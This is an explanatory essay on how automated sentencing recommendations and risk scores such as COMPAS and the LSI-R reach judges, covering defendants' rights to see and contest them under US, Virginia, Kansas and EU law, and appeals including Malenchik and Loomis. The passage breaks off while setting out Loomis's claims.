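# Human Review of Automated Sentencing Recommendations and the Right to Challenge Them

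## How an automated recommendation reaches the judge, and where a defendant can object

An automated sentencing recommendation is a punishment suggested by software, which a judge receives before sentencing a convicted person. It may propose probation instead of prison, or a term of months. It is often based on a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the person is to reoffend from recorded facts such as age and criminal history. Many courts receive only the score, without a suggested punishment. In either case the judge can reject the output, and the law relies on the judge to review it and hear the defendant before passing sentence. This review protects the defendant only if the defendant can learn of the output and contest it in time, and if the judge examines the output rather than just following it.

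The practice is most common in the United States. Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) study of sentencing in Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The list is generous, since the Colorado statute it cites concerns only sex offenders and New York encourages the tools without requiring them. Malaysia has gone further than most American states by using software that recommends the sentence itself.

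### From conviction to sentence

After a defendant pleads guilty to a felony in an American state court, a probation officer usually prepares a presentence report, which tells the judge about the offender and the offence before the sentencing hearing. For *Supervising Sentencing*, O'Leary (2024) surveyed the statutes and court rules of all fifty states and obtained nearly 200 internal agency documents. O'Leary found that every state provides for these reports in at least some felony cases, and that probation or parole officers write them everywhere except Delaware. The report is often the judge's main source of information about the defendant. Some states, including Kentucky, require the officer to include the results of a risk assessment. A risk assessment was attached to the report in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case that tested the practice on appeal, according to the court's opinion,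 which is reprinted in the casebook chapter *Fairness*.

The officer draws mainly on an interview and on law enforcement records. The interview often follows a standard questionnaire about work, schooling, family, drug use and mental health. Most courts do not require a defence lawyer to be present, and a defendant who declines to answer risks having the judge treat silence as a lack of remorse. The records include criminal history databases, police reports and charging documents. Agency policies generally direct the officer to summarise the police account of the crime and include the defendant's version alongside it, rather than conduct a new investigation. That summary can include allegations that never led to a conviction.

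Officers of the Michigan Department of Corrections complete the COMPAS assessment in the same sitting as the presentence interview because the two cover much the same ground, according to the department's *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), a manual for judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. They have done so for every presentence report since February 2014. For an adult, the software estimates the likelihood of arrest within three years on two scales, one for violent felonies and one for non-violent felonies. It also rates "needs" such as substance abuse, education and unstable housing. The underlying scores fall into ten bands, but readers see only Low, Medium or High for risk, and Unlikely, Probable or Highly Probable for need. The presentence report lists the needs in a grid, with a proposed form of supervision beside each, followed by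 the officer's own evaluation and recommended sentence.

Virginia's sentencing guidelines are a set of worksheets that turn the facts of the offence and the criminal record into a recommended punishment. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the guidelines cover about 95% of felony sentencings, and state law authorises probation officers and prosecutors to complete the official worksheets. The prosecutor in a case may therefore be the person who enters the facts behind the recommendation. Officers and prosecutors complete the worksheets in a web application. For drug and property offences, they also fill in a risk assessment form that determines whether the offender qualifies for an alternative to the usual sentence, according to the Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*.

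The judge and the parties receive the presentence report between conviction and sentencing. States differ in how much of it the defence may read. O'Leary notes that South Dakota lets the judge withhold the recommended sentence from the parties. At the hearing, the prosecution and the defence argue over the appropriate punishment, and this is normally the defence's main chance to address the automated output before the judge. In Virginia, the judge must announce in court that the guidelines forms have been reviewed. The judge signs the forms after sentencing, and they become part of the official record.

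### Scores, cut-offs and suggested terms

A judge who receives only a risk score must still decide how to act on it. "High risk" might support a longer term, closer supervision on probation, or a drug treatment programme, and two judges could interpret the same label in opposite ways.

A cut-off turns the score into a recommendation. Most of the scores discussed here are, or closely resemble, weighted checklists, so the whole procedure fits on one line:

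score = (weight 1 × fact 1) + (weight 2 × fact 2) + …, with diversion recommended if the score falls at or below the cut-off.

Diversion means a sentence served outside prison, such as probation or treatment. The cut-off for recommending it is a policy choice, as Virginia's statute clearly shows. According to the text on FindLaw, the legislature told the sentencing commission to build a risk instrument, apply it to felons whose offences were not excluded, and determine whether 25% of them could receive alternative sanctions. With a higher target, some defendants who were not recommended for diversion would have been, though the facts of their cases were the same. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on these tools, notes that a lower threshold for "high risk" catches more people who would reoffend but also mislabels more who would not, and that statistics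 cannot settle which error matters more.

A suggested term or range goes further by proposing the amount of punishment, but it need not contain a prediction. Virginia's guidelines for nonviolent offenders with no violent record reflect the time such offenders actually served before the state abolished discretionary parole in 1995. A defendant who disputes that range is arguing about proportion and past practice, so evidence about the risk of reoffending may not help.

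The phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests something more elaborate than most courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the majority of instruments now in use rely on older statistical methods and not on machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in data. Three names recur:

- COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial package from the company Equivant, formerly Northpointe. The company publishes limited documentation, but outside attempts to reconstruct the scoring point to something close to a weighted sum.
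- The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised) dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology and criminology. Probation services and sentencing courts in many countries use it.
- The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, with weights rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up easily. Courts use it for release before trial, which is why it matters here mainly for what it reveals about judges.

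The two reviewers found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which decides on release from prison and does not pass sentence. The simplicity of checklists should help defendants, because anyone with the items and weights can recompute a score by hand. If a defendant cannot, the reason is more likely that the vendor or agency has not disclosed the items and weights than that the tool is too complex.

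### What a meaningful challenge requires

A defendant needs six safeguards for an objection to have a fair chance of changing the sentence, and any of them can fail even if the others work. They are notice of the tool's output, access to its inputs and scoring, a way to correct errors, an opportunity to add information the tool did not consider, a reasoned answer from the judge, and an appeal.

Notice means that the defendant learns before sentencing that the judge has a score or recommendation, and what it is. Where the law lets the judge withhold the recommendation from the parties, as South Dakota's does, a defendant may be unable to challenge it. Notice on the morning of the hearing may not help much, because checking an old conviction takes time.

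Defendants need access to the information behind a rating as well as the rating itself. In one sample report in the Michigan manual, which the Michigan Department of Corrections adapted from a real case, a 19-year-old defendant had pleaded guilty to carrying a concealed weapon. COMPAS rated his "family criminality" as Probable, and the officer proposed to monitor his contact with his family. In the evaluation, the officer writes that the father served time in jail when the defendant was a teenager. But the family history a few pages later places the jail time before the defendant's birth and describes the father as a positive influence since then. The report also gives two dates of birth almost nine months apart. These discrepancies may be errors made in disguising the file. But a defence lawyer who noticed them would need to know which version the officer had entered and how much it affected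 the rating, and the grid contains neither piece of information.

Procedures for correcting an entry and rerunning the score are often minimal. Under a Nevada agency manual that O'Leary quotes, the officer goes through the criminal history with the defendant at the interview, and a defendant who disputes an entry should contact a lawyer, who can seek a correction from the office that keeps the criminal records. That office is separate from the sentencing court, and the instruction sets no deadline tied to the hearing. Virginia's sentencing commission runs seminars that prepare defence lawyers to challenge the accuracy of worksheets, and regards their knowledge as one of the system's checks. Its own staff also look for errors and resolve most of those they find, but only after the judge has passed sentence, when the court clerk sends in the signed forms. Before then, catching mistakes falls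 largely to the lawyers and the judge.

A defendant may also have new information to offer when nothing in the score is wrong. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool computes its prediction from recorded facts, X. The judge can use X too, but also sees facts about the case that the software never records, U, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also affected by noise, ε, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court, which may carry little information about future conduct. A defendant who tells the court about a new job or a completed treatment programme may be adding to U. This does not change the score, so the defendant is asking for a departure, a decision that differs from the recommendation. Michigan's corrections department accepts that this has to be possible. Its manual calls for professional judgment alongside the tool, to pick up things like undiagnosed mental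 illness or motivation to change, and the needs grid has an "Other" row for problems COMPAS does not assess.

A reasoned answer means that the judge decides the objection and explains the decision. Virginia's required announcement is a much weaker safeguard, because a judge can truthfully announce that the forms have been reviewed without mentioning the entry the defence disputed.

On appeal, a higher court works from the record of the earlier proceedings, so it has little to examine if the defendant never saw the output or the judge did not address an objection. A defendant serving a few months in jail may also be free before the appeal court rules.

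### Wrong facts, a weak tool, or the wrong question

Objections to a score differ in what they attack, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

An objection to an input is the easiest to prove. Suppose a checklist adds two points for each earlier conviction and recommends diversion at nine points or fewer. A defendant with eight points would be recommended for diversion. If the database wrongly lists a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name, his score rises to ten and he loses the recommendation. A certified court record could settle the dispute in minutes, and the remedy is a new score.

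A defendant who objects to the tool's validity disputes whether it predicts what its makers claim for people like those in this court. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine instruments used in sentencing, in which the studies with more than 500 people produced values between 0.57 and 0.75. For Virginia's nonviolent offenders, Stevenson and Doleac calculated 0.579. They then built a rival tool using machine learning and far more data, including race, which reached only 0.591. They judge the state's tool sound on this evidence, and attribute the low figure partly to the similarity of the people it ranks, all of them convicted of low-level nonviolent offences.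 That is a fair defence of the designers, but a defendant can still point out that a tool close to the best the data allow ranks such a pair correctly only about 58 times in 100.

An objection to the outcome a tool predicts is also a challenge to its validity. The Michigan scales predict arrest, and Virginia's score predicts a new felony conviction within three years. Neither is the same as committing a crime, because many offences are never detected, and the number detected depends partly on how many police are looking. Few defendants can test validity from their own files, because it takes data on thousands of other people and an expert to analyse them. Validity is therefore better challenged in a test case than in a short sentencing hearing.

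A party who objects to relevance accepts that the facts are right and that the tool works on average, but disputes its bearing on this person or this decision. The Michigan Department of Corrections states that it uses COMPAS results to plan supervision, not to choose between prison and probation. A defendant whose judge cited a "Highly Probable" need as a reason for prison could object on that ground without contesting any entry. Prosecutors can use the same kind of argument. The department warns that people convicted of sexual assault or domestic violence sometimes score as low risk despite severe or repeated conduct, and it recommends specialised instruments for them. If the judge accepts the objection, the score counts for less in this case but remains valid for others.

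### How to tell whether judges defer

Deference means following a recommendation because it was given, without testing it against the case. Court statistics cannot show it directly. Courts and researchers can most easily measure the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason.

Suppose some judges decide 100 cases without seeing the tool's recommendations, and their decisions match the recommendations in 60. Suppose also that if the same judges could decide the same cases afresh with the recommendations in front of them, they would match in 70. The agreement rate would be 70%, but the tool's influence, meaning the change in decisions caused by showing the recommendations, would be a net shift of 10 percentage points. The agreement rate overstates deference because it includes decisions the judges would have reached on their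 own.

The net figure has its own weakness because it can understate how many outcomes the tool changed. A net shift of 10 could come from 14 decisions that moved towards the recommendation and 4 that moved away from it, which makes 18 changed outcomes. The 14 may not all reflect deference, either. In some, the score may have led the judge to reread the file and find that the criminal record was worse than it had first appeared. That judge was influenced by the score but still reviewed the case. One way to distinguish deference from review is to look at what judges do when the recommendation is wrong and the file contains evidence of the error.

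Real agreement rates call for the same caution. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that judges have agreed with its guidelines in more than 75% of over half a million felony cases. But the ranges for many nonviolent offenders were based on the time such offenders used to serve, so a good deal of agreement was likely even if judges had never opened the worksheets. Judges' own accounts are no more reliable. After a Michigan pilot added COMPAS information to almost 350 presentence reports, the two judges involved wrote that it had not changed their sentences and had helped them match probation conditions to individual needs. They may well be right, but they had no way of knowing what they would have done in the same cases without it.

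To measure how much a tool influences judges, researchers compare similar cases from before and after a court adopts it, or randomly assign which cases come with a recommendation. They rely on these comparisons because no judge can decide a real case twice with a fresh mind.

The most direct measure of the right to challenge a recommendation is how often a defendant's corrections or additions change the sentence the judge would otherwise have imposed. Even a perfect measure of the tool's influence on judges would leave this out. The measure can also rank judges in the opposite order from the agreement rate. Judges who match the tool in 90% of cases but reconsider whenever the defence exposes an error give defendants a real hearing, which defendants do not get from judges who match it in only 40% of cases but never change a sentence after a correction. To collect this figure, a court would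 have to record the sentence and the recommendation before and after the objection, and find comparable cases in which nobody objected. Counting successful objections alone would be misleading, because defendants with better lawyers probably raise more of them and do better for other reasons as well.

Most research on these tools has not measured the effect of a defendant's objection. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the empirical work under three questions: how well the tools predict, how they compare with judges, and how judges respond to the output. In all three, the defendant is someone about whom others make predictions.

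## What the law entitles a defendant to see, correct and add before sentence

Written law protects some of the six safeguards much better than others. A defendant in an American federal court has firm rights to read the presentence report, object to it and have the judge address the objection. Fewer laws give defendants a right to see how software produced a score. The newest laws, in Virginia and the European Union, focus on keeping a human decision-maker in the process.

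### The constitutional minimum in the United States

The Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law, which broadly means a fair procedure. Three Supreme Court decisions apply that guarantee to the information a judge uses to decide a sentence, and all three are older than the automated tools courts now use.

In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), a Pennsylvania judge sentenced a man who had no lawyer and had pleaded guilty to burglary and robbery. The judge treated all his past charges as convictions, although some had ended in dismissal or acquittal. The Supreme Court ruled for the prisoner because the sentence rested on "assumptions concerning his criminal record which were materially untrue." The Court limited its ruling by adding that a judge who searches carefully for the truth and still gets a fact wrong may have given due process. It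 said the missing lawyer mattered because a lawyer could have corrected the record at sentencing.

A defendant whose score counts someone else's conviction has a claim close to Townsend's. But the defendant must normally show that the judge relied on the false fact, which is harder with a score. The judge in *Townsend* read the charges aloud, whereas a judge who calls a defendant "high risk" may never have looked at the entry that raised the score. *Townsend* is even less useful to a defendant who complains that the tool predicts poorly, because a weak estimate is not a false statement about the defendant's past.

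*Williams v. New York* (1949) gave judges wide freedom to choose what information they use at sentencing. A jury convicted Samuel Williams of murder and recommended life in prison. The judge sentenced him to death, citing a presentence investigation that linked him to thirty burglaries for which no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that a judge choosing a punishment needs the fullest possible picture of the offender and that live testimony on every detail would be unworkable. On that reasoning, a judge can consider a risk score without hearing from the officer who completed it or the people who designed it. However, the judge in *Williams* had described the information in open court, and the defence lawyer had not disputed it.

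In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a Florida judge had imposed, against the jury's advice, after reading a presentence report with a confidential section the defence had not seen. The lead opinion held that a state denies due process when it imposes death partly on information the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain." Florida had argued that judges could be trusted to use secret material responsibly. The lead opinion rejected that argument because it implied that the defence lawyer's part in weighing the evidence was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the claim that a judge's review of a score makes the defendant's own review redundant. But only three justices joined that opinion, and the case concerned the death penalty, so a state can argue that less disclosure is enough before a prison term.

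These cases support giving defendants notice and letting them correct false facts. They set no timetable and do not settle whether a defendant may see the weights in a commercial formula. Defendants in *State v. Loomis* and *State v. Walls* later asked state appeal courts to apply the same principles to risk scores.

### Federal Rule 32

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 32 supplies a timetable for the federal courts. Its text, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, sets this sequence:

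| Time before sentencing | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 35 days | The probation officer gives the presentence report to the defendant, the defence lawyer and the prosecutor. |
| Within 14 days of receiving it | The parties send written objections to each other and to the officer, who may investigate further and revise the report. |
| At least 7 days | The officer sends the judge and the parties the report, with any unresolved objections and comments on them. |
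| At the hearing | The judge checks that the defendant and the lawyer have read and discussed the report, deals with the disputes, and lets the defendant speak. |

An officer who meets the first deadline exactly should have all objections 21 days before the hearing, which leaves two weeks to investigate them. These deadlines still apply as of October 2026. The federal rule changes of December 2025 did not amend the criminal rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Amendments to Federal Rules* (2025). A pending proposal would delete Rule 32(h), which requires judges to warn the parties before certain departures from the federal guideline range, because the guidelines no longer use that kind of departure, according to a rules report from U.S. Courts (2026). The proposal would keep the deadlines, and public comment on it closes in February 2027.

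A defendant can waive the 35 days, and a judge can change any of the limits for good cause. U.S. Courts' *Disclosure Process* contains a local rule from western Texas that shortens the periods to 24 days for disclosure and 10 for objections when both sides waive the national limits.

Rule 32 gives defendants the most protection on the federal guidelines, which are themselves a calculated recommendation. The officer must set out the offence level, the criminal history category and the resulting range, so a defence lawyer can redo the calculation and find any wrong step. The rule does not mention risk scores. A score could enter the report as part of the defendant's "history and characteristics" or as other information the court requires. The text does not require the officer to attach the answers and weights used to calculate the score, so a report that gave only the word "High" could satisfy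 the disclosure deadline.

A court may also keep the officer's recommended sentence from the defendant by ordering the officer to disclose it only to the judge. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana does this in its *Local Criminal Rule 32-2*. This practice is easier to defend when the defence has all the facts and the officer is only giving an opinion about them. It would be much harder to defend if the recommendation came from software, because the defence could not check how the program had turned those facts into a sentence.

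Rule 32 does more to help a defendant correct and add information. The defendant can object to omissions from the report as well as errors in it, and a judge may allow a late objection for good cause. If the judge intends to rely on something the officer withheld from the report, such as a confidential source, the judge must summarise it and let the defence comment. Before passing sentence, the judge must also invite the defendant to speak or present mitigating information. The defendant could then describe a completed treatment programme that no score recorded, but might not be able to introduce evidence of it. Judge Michael Mosman, who chairs the committee responsible for the criminal rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* (2026) that Rule 32 grants no right to introduce evidence at sentencing, whereas the rules do give a person that right at hearings to revoke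 supervision.

The judge must rule on each disputed part of the report or decide that no ruling is necessary because the matter will not affect the sentence or the judge will not consider it. This safeguard stops the judge from ignoring an objection, but the judge can still read a disputed "High" rating and state that it will play no part, without deciding whether it was right. The defendant then has to trust that the rating had no effect. If nobody objects to an entry, the judge may accept it as a finding of fact. The court must attach its rulings to any copy of the report that goes to the federal prison service, which helps to prevent an error from affecting the defendant in custody.

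A defendant who wants a vendor's scoring manual or validation study may need a subpoena, a formal demand for documents. The current federal rule on subpoenas for documents refers only to trial. Mosman reports that some courts read this as barring them at other hearings, while many districts already allow them for sentencing. His committee has proposed expressly allowing them at sentencing. The lawyer would have to describe each item with reasonable particularity and seek only documents that the recipient probably holds, that are not reasonably available elsewhere, and that are likely to be admissible. A vendor could still claim that its formula is a trade secret. The proposal is not yet in force. In September 2026, U.S. Courts listed it as awaiting approval by the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy body, after which it would go to the Supreme Court and Congress.

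### Virginia's 2025 statute, clause by clause

Rule 32 does not bind state courts, where sentencing tools are more common. Virginia's legislature addressed these tools in section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), which has been in force since 1 July 2025. The section consists of a definition and three operative sentences.

The definition covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, with machine learning as only one example. Virginia's risk assessment for drug and property offenders, a points checklist that officers complete in a web application, therefore seems to qualify. The word "algorithm" is broad enough to include a checklist, though a prosecutor could object that nobody would call one artificial intelligence.

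The first operative sentence requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision. This changes little, because Virginia judges already passed sentence themselves. The second forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker." A judge who opens a file, sees a recommendation of 30 months and imposes 30 months without reading further has complied, because a human decision-maker was involved. The statute sets no standard for how closely the judge must examine the recommendation and does not require the judge to record anything.

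Only the third sentence concerns defendants. It makes the use of a recommendation or prediction "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law." On its ordinary meaning, this creates no new right, because the defendant must find another law that permits the objection. The sentence does not require anyone to tell the defendant about the output or reveal its inputs, and it provides no remedy. It is probably most useful for answering a prosecutor who argues that a judge may not hear a challenge to an official tool, because the defence could reply that the legislature left the usual objections available.

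Those objections come from elsewhere in the Virginia code. When a court orders a presentence report, section 19.2-299 requires the officer to give the defence lawyer a copy at least five days before sentencing. The defendant may cross-examine the officer about the report and present additional facts. Federal Rule 32 allows 35 days but contains no comparable right to question the officer. The defendant is worse off on appeal, because section 19.2-298.01 bars review of a failure to follow the guidelines procedure, and the words "permitted by law" appear to leave that bar in place.

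### How the protections changed during drafting

Earlier drafts of House Bill 1642, which Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced in January 2025, would have helped defendants more.

| Version | Rule for the decision | Rule for challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January | A qualified person reviews and approves the output before use, and records why they accepted, modified or rejected it | None |
| House committee, 17 January | The output may not be the sole basis for a decision, and a human makes the final decision | None |
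| Senate committee, 12 February | The judge or other responsible official decides, and not solely on the output | Existing challenges apply to the tool and its output |
| Governor's version, adopted 2 April | The same official decides, with human involvement | Existing challenges apply to the output |

The recorded rationale appears only in the bill as introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025). It would have created a written record of how someone treated the recommendation, which a defendant could have used on appeal. But the "qualified human decision maker" did not have to be the judge, so a probation officer could perhaps have approved the score before the judge saw it. The draft also did not require anyone to give the record to the defence.

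Two weeks after Hayes filed the bill, a House committee of the Virginia General Assembly replaced the record with the ban on using an output as the sole basis for a decision. The committee's list of covered decisions omitted sentencing but included "adjudication," which a court might have read broadly. A Senate committee put sentencing back and added the provision on challenges. Both chambers passed that version and sent it to the Governor as *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025). It still barred decisions made "solely" on an output.

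Governor Glenn Youngkin then proposed the wording that became law. In *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), the Virginia Division of Legislative Services called the reference to a human decision-maker "clarifying language" and told members that his amendments removed the requirement about challenges to the use of a tool. That description is easy to misread, because the act as finally passed by the Virginia General Assembly keeps the sentence on challenges but limits it to the use of a tool's recommendations and predictions. It no longer lists the use of the tool itself as a separate ground for challenge. The House accepted the changes 96 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025). The summary on that page still includes the old ban on using an output as the sole basis, so a lawyer who relied on it would think the statute stronger than it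 is.

The change from "solely" to "involvement" probably matters less in practice than it seems. The judge who copied the 30-month recommendation might have broken the earlier rule, but the defendant would have had to prove that nothing else influenced the sentence. That would be almost impossible without recorded reasons, because nearly every judge also has a charge and a criminal record on file. Still, the earlier wording would have given defendants an argument that the final statute does not. The loss of that separate ground could matter in a different kind of case, where a prosecutor argues that the legislature meant to exclude attacks on a tool's validity. The defence could answer that objecting to the use of a prediction naturally includes objecting that the tool predicts badly.

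Hayes's descriptions fit both versions. Pope's *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?* reports that, before the Governor acted, Hayes told a reporter that no decision would be made with these tools "without human intervention." In April, he described the aim as preventing over-reliance on them, Pope (2025) reported in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*. The statute achieves the first aim but provides no way to measure over-reliance.

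The court reporters' trade association lobbied the Governor's office and credits his recommendation with introducing human oversight, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), an article in the association's own magazine, The JCR. But every earlier draft already required a human decision or human approval.

The Virginia General Assembly's later *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) shows what a more explicit disclosure right might look like. It would require police to name the AI they used in an investigation, including risk scoring, and describe what it did. The defence would receive that information, and residents could sue an agency that failed to comply. But the bill deals with police work and would not change the existing wording on sentencing and challenges. In February 2026, a House committee postponed it to the next session, according to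 *HB1294* (2026), a page from VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics.

### Access to the assessment in Kansas

Kansas law provides the access to assessments that Virginia's statute leaves out. Its law on presentence reports closes "risk and needs assessments" to the public but makes them accessible to the parties and the sentencing judge, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Presentence investigation report*. A defendant can therefore ask for the assessment itself instead of accepting a one-word summary. *State v. Walls* concerned a defendant's access to such an assessment.

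The same law requires the report to identify the source of each earlier conviction it lists, along with any documents that could verify it. The officer must attach the documents already obtained. A lawyer who suspects that a conviction belongs to somebody else can start with these records. If a defendant disputes the criminal history in writing, a companion provision, section 21-6814, requires the state to prove it.

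That procedure covers criminal history, but a risk assessment may also include questions about friends, work or attitudes. The access provision does not set out how to contest those answers or require the officer to rerun the score after a correction. It also does not specify whether "assessments" includes a vendor's weights. A defendant might receive the completed questionnaire and the total score without being able to tell how many points each answer contributed.

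### Oversight and explanation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from the design of the system, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems listed in an annex. One entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This includes software that suggests a sentence to a judge, but not purely administrative uses such as anonymising judgments. Another entry covers certain systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. The Act defines those authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so a probation service's score may count as high-risk even if the court never runs the software. The Act also bans some systems, including those that predict a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits.

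The Act may not cover some simple checklists. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. A form whose points a committee chose would probably be excluded. A score whose weights came from a statistical model is harder to classify. Virginia's definition is much wider on this point, but the duties attached to it are more limited.

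Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules require more of a court than Virginia's "involvement" does. However, a judge with the power to reject recommendations could still accept every one, and Article 14 would not entitle the defendant to a hearing about it.

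Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation could help a defendant prepare an appeal. But the right concerns a decision already taken, so it does not guarantee an explanation before the sentencing hearing, and it includes no power to correct an input. EU or national law can also restrict it. Article 26 comes closer to the notice a defendant needs because it requires users of many high-risk systems to inform the people affected, but for law enforcement uses the Act refers to separate data protection rules.

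Defendants cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules. The EU postponed the duties for these systems in 2026, and those for the listed court and law enforcement uses now begin on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it is unlikely to help a defendant much before then.

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law on personal data in criminal justice, already requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. National or EU law may authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. According to the preamble, the person should also be able to give their view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

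The Directive applies to criminal courts, with limits. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, and member states may apply their ordinary criminal procedure to rights of access and correction when the data are in a case file. A defendant would therefore normally have to raise the matter with the judge who received the score.

The word "solely" is the larger obstacle, because a judge who considers a score and then passes sentence has not left the decision to the machine. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a similar provision in the EU's general data protection law, so a defendant could argue by analogy that a probation service makes an automated decision when it produces a score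 on which judges rely heavily. The analogy is uncertain because credit agencies and lenders are private companies, whereas a criminal court has an independent duty to judge the case. The defendant would also need evidence of how strongly judges draw on the score.

In its 2025 guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals, UNESCO calls for human oversight, transparency about the use of AI, and ways to contest it. The guidelines are not binding, so a defendant could cite them to support an argument but could not enforce them.

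## What happened when defendants challenged risk scores on appeal

Defendants in several American states have asked appeal courts to overturn their sentences because the judge had seen a risk score. Most lost. Many of the opinions describe what the defence could see, what it objected to and what the judge said about the score, so they still show how the safeguards work in practice. One defendant, John Keith Walls, won a new sentencing hearing in Kansas after the trial court had refused to let his lawyer read the assessment behind his score.

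### Indiana: a score without the scoring sheets

Anthony Malenchik was 20 when an Indiana judge sentenced him for receiving stolen property and for being a habitual offender. His presentence report included a detailed breakdown of his LSI-R score of 41, which was in the "High Risk/Needs" category. It also included his result on the SASSI, a questionnaire that screens for drug and alcohol problems. The judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing and imposed six years, with two suspended.

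On appeal, Malenchik argued that the tools were unreliable and that they counted family trouble and poverty against him. He also complained that the defence does not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. This was a serious gap, because much of the LSI-R depends on the officer's opinion, and without the sheets a defendant cannot tell which opinions raised the score. The officer records facts such as convictions, but also judges the defendant's attitudes, companions and family life. On many questions, the officer chooses from answers that range from no need for improvement to a very clear and strong need.

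The Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*. Justice Dickson (2010) wrote for all five judges that defendants receive the presentence report, so they know their test results and can offer contrary evidence or challenge how the officer administered the test. But a lawyer who can't see the answers the officer recorded would struggle to show that the officer administered the test badly.

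The court did more to limit how judges may use a score. Judges cannot treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance (a fact that supports a longer or shorter sentence) or use it to determine the length of the term. Dickson reasoned that the officer's ratings might not match the judge's own findings from the evidence. Judges may use a score to decide whether to suspend part of a sentence, how to design probation and which treatment to order. The court encouraged judges to use the tools within those limits, and disapproved of an earlier ruling in which a lower appeal court had resisted them.

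The court then found that Malenchik's judge had not treated the scores as an aggravating circumstance. The judge had also cited Malenchik's criminal record, his dishonesty and the fact that he was on probation at the time of the offence. According to a footnote in the opinion, the transcript lacked punctuation, so the justices could not tell whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high" according to the scores, or had said that according to the scores there was work to do. The first reading would make the scores evidence of danger rather than just a reason for treatment. The court affirmed the sentence without deciding which reading was right.

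On the same day, the court decided the appeal of a defendant who wanted the judge to give his score more weight. A jury had convicted J.S. of molesting a twelve-year-old child, and his LSI-R score of 13 put him in the low-risk category. The judge discounted the score, saying he had been advised it was not a good measure in sexual abuse cases, and imposed eight years in prison without probation. In *J.S. v. State*, Dickson (2010) found no error. A score could not be a mitigating circumstance, and Indiana's appeal courts do not review how much weight a judge gives to a reason, so the judge was free to ignore a favourable score. He may well have been right about the tool, since Michigan's corrections department gives a similar warning about COMPAS, but the appeal did not test the advice he had received.

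### *State v. Loomis*: what Wisconsin's court counted as access

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

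The presentence report included COMPAS bar charts that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the results of the risk tools. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

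Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He added that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge heard this testimony only after sentencing Loomis, so accepting it would have meant undoing his own decision. He refused the request, and the case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

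Loomis made three due process claims there. He argued that the secrecy of COMPAS prevented him from checking its accuracy, that the scores described groups and so denied him an individual sentence, and that the software improperly used his sex as a factor.

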